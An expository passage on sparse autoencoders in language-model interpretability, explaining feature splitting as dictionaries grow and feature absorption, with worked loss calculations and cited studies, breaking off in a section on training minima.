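# Feature splitting and absorption: are dictionary features a language model's own concepts?

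## What is a dictionary feature, and when would it count as a model's concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is an entry in a large learned dictionary and is called a feature, or latent. Researchers give many features names, such as "Arabic script" or "DNA sequence", because they become active on text of that kind and on little else. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies how networks compute their outputs. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

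The named entries in a dictionary change when a researcher trains a larger dictionary on the same model. Some split into narrower entries, and some no longer respond to cases that their names cover. So although a named entry looks like one of the model's own concepts, whether it is one depends on what the dictionary contains and on what "the model's concept" means.

### Activations, directions and superposition

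A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, which later layers read and add to. A vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and interpretability researchers try to find out which aspects of that point carry which information.

Many neurons, the single coordinates of an activation, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most researchers therefore work with directions in the activation space instead of single neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a property as a direction, which need not line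 up with any neuron, and an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. In the classic example from word vectors, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, from a weak version, that some concepts are. They find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one. Days of the week are a well-known case, which some models arrange in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. However, Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that researchers still disagree about whether the circle is itself a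 feature or a by-product of several correlated one-dimensional features.

A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model could plausibly use far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra properties by letting directions overlap. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. If each property is rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to pass five properties through two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important properties when all five were common, but stored additional ones in overlapping directions when they were rare.

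Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example that one can check by hand. Two independent properties, f₁ and f₂, are each present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0), and both are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first property and a negative h as the second errs only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, this decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each property, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the properties are. The storage scheme works because the properties are rare and the decoder is nonlinear, and an SAE relies on both conditions.

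The researchers wrote the list of properties for these toy networks, so superposition is an established fact there. Nobody has such a list for a real language model. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in real models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. It therefore helps to distinguish underlying features from latents. An underlying feature is a property that the model itself represents, if such units exist. A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary, and it may or may not match an underlying feature.

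### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that each activation really is the sum of a few directions from a large stock. An SAE tries to learn the stock from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights and the b terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of f is either zero or positive, and a latent "fires" when its entry is positive. The length of f, written m, is the dictionary size or width, and it usually exceeds n several times over. The decoder equation is easier to read as a sum:

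x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where dᵢ, the i-th column of W_dec, is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. Each latent thus has two learned parts. Its row of the encoder determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it contributes when it does. Nothing forces the two to stay in step.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

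The squared error is small when the reconstruction is accurate. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the activity of the latents, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The simplest choice for S(f) is the sum of the entries of f, called the L1 penalty. It would be better to penalise the number of active latents directly, and the average of that number, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity. But as Barez and colleagues explain, a count provides almost no gradient to train on. With the L1 penalty, a network could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of f and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so researchers typically fix the length of each direction at one. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries for each activation, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

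With more directions than dimensions, there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum, and the sparsity penalty selects among them by favoring sums with few terms. The penalty reflects the researcher's assumption about how the model stores information. The loss contains no term for concepts, whether human or machine, or for what the model later does with the activation. Because training never involved the latents' effects on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as a separate check on what training had found.

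The researcher has to choose the layer, the text that supplies the activations, the dictionary size, the strength of the sparsity penalty (or the value of k), the architecture and the random seed. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation samples. They found no single satisfactory measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used a combination of manual inspection, firing rates, reconstruction error and tests on toy models. The researcher's choices affect the results, and a result is method-dependent if it varies with those choices while the model stays the same.

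### From a latent to a label

Training produces latents with numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires, and look for what those passages have in common. When there are millions of latents, they use another language model to do this. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 40 short passages per latent, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a brief interpretation. They estimated the cost at $200 for a million latents.

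Paulo and colleagues found that a latent's label depends on which passages it is based on. Labels based only on the most strongly activating passages tend to be specific but fail on the latent's weaker activations, while labels based on samples from the whole range can be too broad to mean much. A label is therefore a hypothesis about when the latent fires. To test it, they give a second model the label and a mixed set of passages, and ask it to predict which ones activate the latent.

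Precision and recall measure how well a latent matches a property. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the property is present, and recall is the share of the property's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. A latent can have high precision and still miss occurrences of its property, as the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues does. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Yet in a random sample of text, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different latent specific to Arabic script fired on each of them instead.

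A list of activating passages cannot reveal those misses, because it leaves out the passages on which the latent fails to fire. To find them, researchers need an independent way of knowing where the property occurs. For Arabic, the character codes are enough. For properties without such a marker, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations from labelled examples, which gives a direction along which the property can be read. They can then compare the probe's direction with a latent's by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

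Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, did this for the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent looks like a detector for words that start with S and reaches an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". They also found that the balance between precision and recall changes with the sparsity setting. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in dictionaries with a high L0. So how well the model appears to detect a letter depends partly on the method.

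Labels can also be wrong, and even a convincing label does not show that training found a direction that matters to the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports tests on labelled datasets that found some latents whose automatic descriptions suited the task, some whose descriptions were wrong, and some that predicted a dataset's categories but were unrelated to what those categories meant. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which people looked for a pattern in the sentences that most activated a given direction. The participants found one in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and 82% for random directions, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. More recently, SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random starting values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, while fully trained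 ones scored 0.90.

A latent's effect on the model's output is better evidence. In an ablation, the researcher sets a latent's activation to zero, lets the model continue, and measures what changes. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent on a short passage, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop, as one would expect from the label. Some latents have a simple description only in terms of their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues report one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the content of the passages on which it fires has no simple description.

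### Three claims about a latent

Calling a latent "the model's concept" is difficult partly because researchers define "concept" differently. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no human name. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that research on SAEs lacks a principled definition and propose treating a concept as a set of data points. On this view, learning a concept means aligning the set a person has in mind with a set the model induces. The match is generally many-to-many, so one concept can involve several latents and one latent can involve several concepts. The pairing can also depend on whether one starts from the concept or the latent.

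Even with a definition, someone who says that a latent is the model's concept of mathematics may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the latent is a useful description, meaning that its label predicts its firing well enough for some purpose, such as sorting documents or spotting a topic. This can be true even if the latent plays no part in the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues point out that a dictionary could in theory pick up regularities in the text that appear in the activations but don't affect what the network does.

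A stronger claim is that the latent tracks a property that the model represents. For this to be true, the activations must contain information about the property, and the latent must fire when the property occurs and not otherwise. Precision, recall and comparison with a probe help test the claim but do not quite settle it, because even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable, as Shi and colleagues observe. Interventions can provide further evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing the latent removes the behaviour associated with the concept, whether activating it alone produces that behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to the concept.

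The strongest claim is that the latent is one of the units the model computes with, meaning that the model uses this property directly rather than other properties from which it could be derived. Suppose a sea chart lists how far north and how far east each buoy is from a lighthouse. A reader can calculate exactly how far each buoy lies to the north-east, and changing the listed numbers changes that distance too. The chart contains the information, but it has no north-east column. Similarly, a latent can track a property faithfully, and ablating it can have exactly the expected effect, even though the model computes with different units.

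Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a feature. The first is that the activations encode the feature's value, and the second is that a stated kind of decoder can read it accurately. The third is that the feature's actual direction has been recovered. The fourth is that replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and the fifth is that interventions alter behaviour by the expected route. The sixth is that an account correctly predicts what the model would do in situations not used to build it. They warn that a claim at one level does not necessarily imply those below it, and that reading values accurately does not establish that the right directions have been found. The tracking claim draws mainly on evidence about encoding, reading and intervention. The claim about units also needs the right directions and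 an account of the computation that holds up in new cases.

### Canonical units and the question they raise

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no rival versions, a complete set includes every feature the analysis needs, and an atomic set contains no unit that divides into smaller ones. A latent for "blue square" would not be atomic if the model represents blue and square separately. If SAEs reliably found a canonical set, its members would be the obvious candidates for the units the model works with.

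Atomicity is hard to apply to nested concepts. Chanin and colleagues call two features parent and child when the child is present only if the parent is, as "algebra" is present only where "mathematics" is. A model might represent both, and a latent for either could then have an accurate label. If a dictionary had a latent for only one of them, it would be incomplete, but that would not make the latent's label wrong.

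The early work on language models did not assume that a canonical set of features exists. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". When they fitted a dictionary to a second language model, trained from a different random seed, they found another Arabic-script latent whose activations correlated with those of the original at 0.91. They saw this as a hint that features have some existence beyond a single model. Leask and colleagues are more doubtful about whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

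Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for mathematics, and a larger one trained on the same activations has latents for algebra and geometry instead. The model's weights have not changed. The change in dictionary doesn't by itself show which of the three claims about the mathematics latent still holds: that it is a useful description, that it tracks a property the model represents, or that it is one of the model's units. The larger dictionary might have exposed finer properties that the model represents alongside the general one, or it might have split the same information into pieces because doing so lowers the loss. These possibilities predict different relations between the old latents and the new ones, and researchers can look for these relations by training dictionaries of increasing size on one model.

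## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 on a one-layer language model. They trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same activations and looked for groups of latents that respond to related text. They found what they called feature splitting, in which the larger dictionaries had more latents in each group and each latent responded to a narrower range of text.

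### From one base64 latent to many

Their most detailed example is base64, a way of writing computer data as text using 64 characters, most of them letters and digits. In the 512-latent dictionary, a single latent seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three latents in its place, which together fire on about the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

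Two of the three latents were easy to label. One fires mainly on letters in base64 strings and the other mainly on digits. They raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this difference to how the input is split into tokens. Two neighbouring digits would form one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. Distinguishing the two cases therefore helps the model predict the next token even when the string is random.

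It was not obvious what made the third latent fire. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This suggested that the latent fires on base64 strings that encode ASCII text, meaning ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. To check, the researchers decoded the passages that most strongly activated each of the three latents. Every four base64 characters encode three characters of text, so a passage cut from the middle of a string decodes correctly only from the right starting point. To allow for this, they used the stretch of each passage that decoded to the most printable characters. Only the third latent's top passages contained readable text.

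The researchers were not looking for different kinds of base64, so they are unlikely to have read the distinction into the dictionary. But the test covers only the strongest activations, so it does not establish how much encoded text the latent misses.

Splitting also explained some latents that had looked like mistakes. The 512-latent dictionary has many that fire on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" that begins a longer word. Such a detector would be a poor use of this layer's capacity, because simple statistics on what usually follows each token would have the same effect. In the larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents that the single latent had blended together, which fire in different contexts and have different effects on the output.

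### Mathematics, physics and a pattern that is not a tree

For technical writing, Bricken and colleagues linked latents across dictionaries by the similarity of their activations. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fires and once on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. This lets a narrow latent match a broad one, because the broad latent should fire on nearly all of the narrow one's tokens, even if the narrow one doesn't fire on most of the broad one's. They drew a link wherever the value exceeded about 0.4.

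The smallest dictionary has three latents for tokens in technical settings. One fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of general mathematical words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The finer latents in the 16,384-latent dictionary raise the probability of more specific words: "dataset" and "classifier" for machine learning, "quotient" and "subgroup" for abstract algebra and topology, and "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" for gravitation and field theory. Training did not use these effects on the output, so they are evidence that the model uses the finer distinctions.

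As the dictionary grows, some latents split and others merge, so a finer latent can be linked to several coarser ones. The links therefore don't form a tree, as they would if larger dictionaries only divided each concept into subtypes. For example, a latent for "the" in physics could have two parents if one coarse latent covered "the" in technical text and another covered physics. Individual links are weak evidence, though, because the researchers chose the 0.4 threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw, and a different threshold would add some mergers and remove others.

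### Splitting and new coverage in a larger model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same effect in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a layer halfway through the model. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific.

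These dictionaries differ less in size than their names suggest, because many of their latents are "dead", meaning they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. The San Francisco family grew about as fast as the number of live latents, but it is only one family, and the researchers picked it as an illustration.

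Larger dictionaries also contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries, but nothing related in the same region of the smallest. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they compared how often each name occurs in text with whether a dictionary has a latent for it. The dictionaries almost always had latents for frequently mentioned elements, but not for rarely mentioned ones. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have an even chance of covering a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

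Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They also point out that a concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

When a researcher enlarges a dictionary, some of the new latents divide up what an old latent already covered, and others cover something new. Many of the old latents also survive. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match at every larger size up to 131,072, although they worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The well-known examples of splitting therefore make it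 seem that more of a dictionary changes than actually does.

### Detecting a split within one dictionary

Chanin and colleagues devised a test for feature splitting that needs only one dictionary, which avoids having to match latents between dictionaries of different sizes. The test also needs examples labelled for the property of interest. It uses a k-sparse probe, which is a linear probe limited to k latents. To choose the latents, they first fit a probe to all of them with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They keep the k latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone. They then raise k one step at a time, up to 15, and count a split whenever adding a latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

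In one dictionary for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, the F1 score for "starts with L" rises clearly when k goes from one to two. The dictionary has one latent for words that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for those with a capital "L", so neither covers the whole property. For the letter N, the score hardly changes as k increases, so one latent identifies the property nearly as well as several do.

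Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 after inspecting cases like this one, in which the jump was between 0.05 and 0.1. As a simplified example, suppose that every latent has perfect precision and that two of them together fire on every occurrence of the property. If the first alone fires on 80% of occurrences, its F1 score is 2 × 0.8/1.8, or about 0.89, and the second adds 0.11. If the first fires on 90%, the second adds 0.05. The test would miss a second latent that contributes less than about 6% of the occurrences, so it is suited to finding a few large pieces. It also doesn't show whether a smaller dictionary would have had one latent for the whole property.

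In the dictionaries Chanin and colleagues tested, splits were more common when fewer latents fired at once. Splitting therefore depends on sparsity as well as dictionary size, and a researcher can increase it by requiring more sparsity. Chanin and colleagues don't think splits of this kind are necessarily a problem, because the pieces are easy to recognise and whether one latent for L or two is more useful depends on the purpose.

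### Three readings of a split

The examples don't show what the model itself contains. The most specific latents might be its real units, which small dictionaries lump together. They might instead be combinations of a smaller number of basic units. Or the model might represent a continuous range, which a dictionary divides into as many pieces as its size allows.

Latents from the same family have decoder directions that lie close together, as Bricken and colleagues found when they mapped the directions from their three dictionaries. This fits all three readings, because the directions could lie close together if the latents were real units with similar effects on the output, combinations that share a part, or neighbouring pieces of a range. Telling the readings apart requires more specific predictions.

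#### Small dictionaries as summaries

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that a dictionary of unlimited size would return. On this view, the model stores these "true features" in tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the output produce similar activations. A dictionary with too few latents gives a coarser summary of the same features. If so, the choice of dictionary size matters less than one might expect, since each size shows the same features at a different resolution.

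If this reading is right, splitting should stop once every true feature has its own latent, and each division along the way should correspond to a difference in what the model does. The mathematics and physics latents fit the second prediction, and Bricken and colleagues give a reason why such narrow units might be useful to a model. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. A model could represent "the" and the subject with separate features, which would seem more economical, but in a one-layer model the effects of those features on the score of each possible next word add up. The score for "Lagrangian" would be the sum of the support it gets for often following "the" and the support it gets for being a physics word. A dedicated unit for "the" in physics could make sharper predictions than that sum allows. Bricken and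 colleagues thought this explanation was true to some extent, but acknowledged that their sparsity penalty might also be favouring narrow latents.

The appeal to unlimited size faces a mathematical difficulty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) concludes that splitting would continue indefinitely as the dictionary grows. Suppose two latents with unit directions d₁ and d₂ fire on an activation with strengths a and b. Their L1 penalty is λ(a + b), where λ is the penalty's weight. A single latent pointing along ad₁ + bd₂ would give the same reconstruction, and its strength would be the length of that vector, which is less than a + b unless the two directions coincide. With a = b = 1 and directions at right angles, the penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. If latents are plentiful, replacing every such pair therefore lowers the training loss. The process can end only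 when each activation has a latent pointing straight at it from the decoder's offset. Two activations would share a latent only if they lay in the same direction from that offset. Such a dictionary would catalogue the training data and reveal nothing about the model's units.

Dorrell's argument applies to an ideal form of dictionary learning, with no restrictions on when a latent can fire. The encoder of a real SAE is much simpler and may be unable to single out every direction. Even so, we cannot define the true features as whatever an unlimited dictionary would return. Rescuing the conjecture would require finding a range of finite dictionary sizes over which splitting pauses.

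The amount of splitting may also depend on the kind of decomposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer language model instead of its activations, and required that the pieces irrelevant to a given input could be removed in any combination without harming the output. They saw less splitting than in transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate what a layer computes. This does not refute the conjecture, because a model's weights and activations need not divide the same way.

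#### Fine latents as combinations

The post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argues that splitting more likely reflects the sparsity penalty than the nature of the model's features. Till imagines a model with two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. Ideally, an SAE with three latents would learn one for each feature. But it may do better with one latent for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for the two together, because it then needs only one active latent instead of two when both are present. This leaves no latent to represent the rare feature.

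Replacing the rare feature's latent with a combined latent lowers the loss only if the combination is common enough. Suppose that every feature has strength 1, the directions are at right angles and λ is 0.1. The combined latent reduces the penalty by about 0.06 each time the two common features occur together. Leaving out the rare feature raises the loss by 0.9 each time it occurs, because it adds an error of 1 but removes the penalty of 0.1 on its latent. The replacement therefore lowers the loss if the combination is more than about 15 times as frequent as the rare feature. Frequency differences that large are normal in language.

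Adding a fourth latent to the dictionary would not necessarily lead the SAE to represent the rare feature. If the two common features occur together in varying proportions, the SAE might use the new latent for a second combination of them instead. Till applies the same reasoning to the mathematics latents. Suppose the model has separate features for the token "the", mathematical prose, topology and abstract algebra. A small dictionary would have room for the frequent combination of "the" and mathematical prose. A larger one could add a latent for "the" in mathematical prose about topology and another for "the" in mathematical prose about abstract algebra. The latents would become more specific as the dictionary grew, even though the model's own features were broad.

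On this reading, the direction of a fine latent should be roughly a weighted sum of the directions of its parts, and a suitable change to the training should recover those parts. Till proposed penalising latents whose directions overlap. If the underlying features are nearly at right angles, the penalty should do little harm to reconstruction and should free latents for features that combinations had displaced. The reading also predicts that a dictionary will contain many variations on common themes but lack rare concepts. The eleven San Francisco latents and the missing London boroughs fit this prediction, but they are weak support because any dictionary that is too small will omit rare concepts.

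#### A continuous range cut into pieces

Bricken and colleagues raised a third possibility, that a model might represent some properties as "feature manifolds". These are continuous shapes that occupy several dimensions, such as a circle or a curved surface. There may be no unique way to describe such a shape with a finite list of directions, and they suggested that this might be why splitting continued.

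In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points spread around a circle, which has no natural divisions. The latents tiled the circle, each firing on its own arc, and the arcs became shorter as the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. If real latents arise in this way, splitting should continue until adding latents no longer reduces the loss, and the boundaries between the pieces should not correspond to any boundary in the model. Neighbouring latents should also have almost identical directions.

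Splitting could leave many rarer features without a latent. If all features were simple on-or-off properties, an SAE with N latents would do best to learn the N most common ones. But if dividing a common manifold among more latents keeps lowering the loss, it may lower the loss more than learning another rare feature would. In one simulation with a single manifold among otherwise discrete features, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. The chemical elements and other concepts that Templeton and colleagues examined do not show this pattern. As the number of live latents grew, concepts gained a latent at proportionately lower frequencies, as one would expect if most new latents went to new concepts.

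How far SAEs tile a manifold also depends on its shape. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the SAEs stopped tiling early. The researchers do not know which case is closer to real language models, so they leave open whether large dictionaries waste latents on tiling.

The same reading may not hold for every family. A model could have separate units for kinds of base64, build "the" in physics out of two broader features, and represent places in and around San Francisco along a continuum. Till's reading has a consequence that researchers can check in a single dictionary. In his example, the combined latent improves sparsity only if the latents for the individual features stay inactive when it fires. A latent with a general label would then miss some of the cases its label covers, as the "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues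 found misses "short".

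## Why does a general feature stop firing on some of its own instances?

The "starts with S" latent that misses "short" is an example of what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. A latent for a general property doesn't fire on some instances of it, and a more specific latent represents the property there instead. Till's combined latents arise from features that often occur together, while absorption is clearest when one feature never occurs without the other. In that case, one can calculate how much the training loss falls when the general latent doesn't fire on those instances.

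### The loss with and without the gap

Suppose a model represents a parent feature and a child feature by two perpendicular unit vectors, p and c. The parent is present in 25% of inputs. The child is present in 5%, always with the parent. Each has strength 1 when present, so the activation is p in 20% of inputs, p + c in 5%, and zero in the rest.

An SAE with two latents could give the first, the parent, the decoder direction p and the second the direction c. It could instead keep p for the parent and give the second latent the sum of both directions, scaled to length one, (p + c)/√2. If the second latent then fires at √2, it reconstructs p + c on its own, and the parent can stay at zero.

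| Activation | Share of inputs | Separate latents (parent, child) | Absorbing latents (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| p + c | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, √2 |
| zero | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With separate latents, the expected L1 cost is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorbing latents, it is 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.271. L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so any positive weight on the penalty makes the absorbing pair cheaper. (In practice an L1 penalty also makes latents fire slightly too weakly, but allowing for this does not change which pair is cheaper, as long as the penalty is low enough for separate latents to fire at all.)

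The absorbing pair lowers the total strength of the active latents by 2 − √2, or about 0.59, each time the child occurs, however common the parent is. A larger dictionary could not lower it further without losing accuracy. When directions of length one add up to an activation, their strengths total at least the length of that activation, and the absorbing pair already reaches this minimum on every input. The pair loses no accuracy because the child never occurs without the parent, so the child latent can always add the parent's direction without error.

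Training changes weights gradually, so it also matters whether a small amount of absorption helps. Chanin and colleagues prove that it does. In their proof, a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent latent has encoder row p − δc and decoder direction p, and the child latent has encoder row c and decoder direction c + δp. On an input with both features, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

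(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

for every δ. If both features occur with probability p₁₁ and the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected penalty is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀. It falls steadily as δ rises, so full absorption is cheapest.

Part of the reduction in the sparsity penalty comes from the proof's assumption that the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one. In the worked example, this would make the final penalty 0.25 instead of 0.271. If the length is held at one, the penalty on a joint input becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1. An SAE that started with the correct latents would therefore lower its loss by moving away from them. However, the proof covers only this family of weights and does not establish where training from a random start ends up.

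### A toy model with known features

To find out why, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations made from four features. The features had random directions at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly.

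The researchers then let the second feature occur only with the first, keeping its overall frequency at 5%. The latents for the two independent features stayed the same, but the other two latents showed absorption. In sample activations from *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post about the same setup, the child latent fired at 1.42, close to √2, when both parent and child were present, and the parent latent did not fire. The penalty's weight was only 0.00003, which fits the calculation that any positive weight is enough to cause absorption.

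The encoder and decoder no longer match in either latent. The parent latent's encoder detects the parent without the child, but its decoder still adds only the parent direction. The child latent's encoder detects the child, but its decoder adds both the parent and child directions. In the worked example, the parent's encoder row is p − c, which gives 1 on the activation p and 0 on p + c. The cosine similarity between encoder and decoder is about 0.71 for both latents.

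This makes the gap easy to overlook. The parent latent's decoder direction is exactly right, so comparing it with a probe reveals nothing wrong, and every passage on which the latent fires contains the parent. Ablating the parent latent on an input that contains the child would change nothing, even if the model relied on the parent there. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder could help detect absorption, but note that such a mismatch may have other causes.

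Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary slightly, the parent latent still fired weakly on some inputs containing both parent and child. In the post's examples, it fired at 0.20 when the parent had strength 1, at 0.10 when the parent had strength 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. These figures fit a child latent that adds the parent at a strength of about 0.8 each time, with the parent latent adding whatever is missing. At 0.75 the child latent adds slightly too much, which the parent latent cannot correct because latents cannot fire negatively. When absorption is partial, the parent latent's activation is therefore a poor measure of the parent's strength.

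Absorption can also occur when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. The post describes a child feature that occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. A latent along (p + c)/√2 cannot accurately reconstruct the child alone, because it also adds the absent parent. Absorption then lowers the penalty but adds some reconstruction error, and the balance depends on the penalty's weight. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.61 with a weight of 0.005 and did not fire with a weight of 0.02.

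Absorption does not require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues also trained a variant of the TopK autoencoder that has no penalty term and limits the average number of active latents, here to two per input. On average, 2.14 of the data's twelve features were present at once, so giving each feature its own latent that fired whenever the feature was present would have exceeded the limit. Absorbing the only parent feature into its child lowers the average to 1.90, and the SAE learned this solution.

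### Nested latents in an optimal dictionary

Dorrell shows that absorption does not depend on the toy features being at right angles. Suppose a child latent fires only when a parent latent does, and the angle between their decoder directions is θ. Tilting the child's direction to add a small amount ε of the parent's, and lowering the parent latent by ε on the same inputs, leaves the reconstruction the same but changes the L1 penalty by about −ε(1 − cos θ). The penalty falls unless the two directions coincide, so an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one does.

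Splitting and absorption both avoid such pairs, and both make the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the parent latent with a latent for each child. Absorption keeps a parent latent for the cases that no child latent covers, and Dorrell describes it as splitting with a category for "none of the other children".

This argument also concerns an ideal dictionary, but Dorrell tested its condition on a real one, an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. He checked about 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents and found none that broke the condition on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs did break it when the SAE processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code. On French text, for example, one latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The separation between latents therefore depends on the training text as well as the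 dictionary, and can disappear on other text.

### Does training reach the minimum?

These arguments concern which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may stop at a different one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) traces absorption to such stopping points. It analyses a simplified loss that is accurate when features are so rare that they mostly occur one at a time. This loss has many "partial minima", at which no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the loss.

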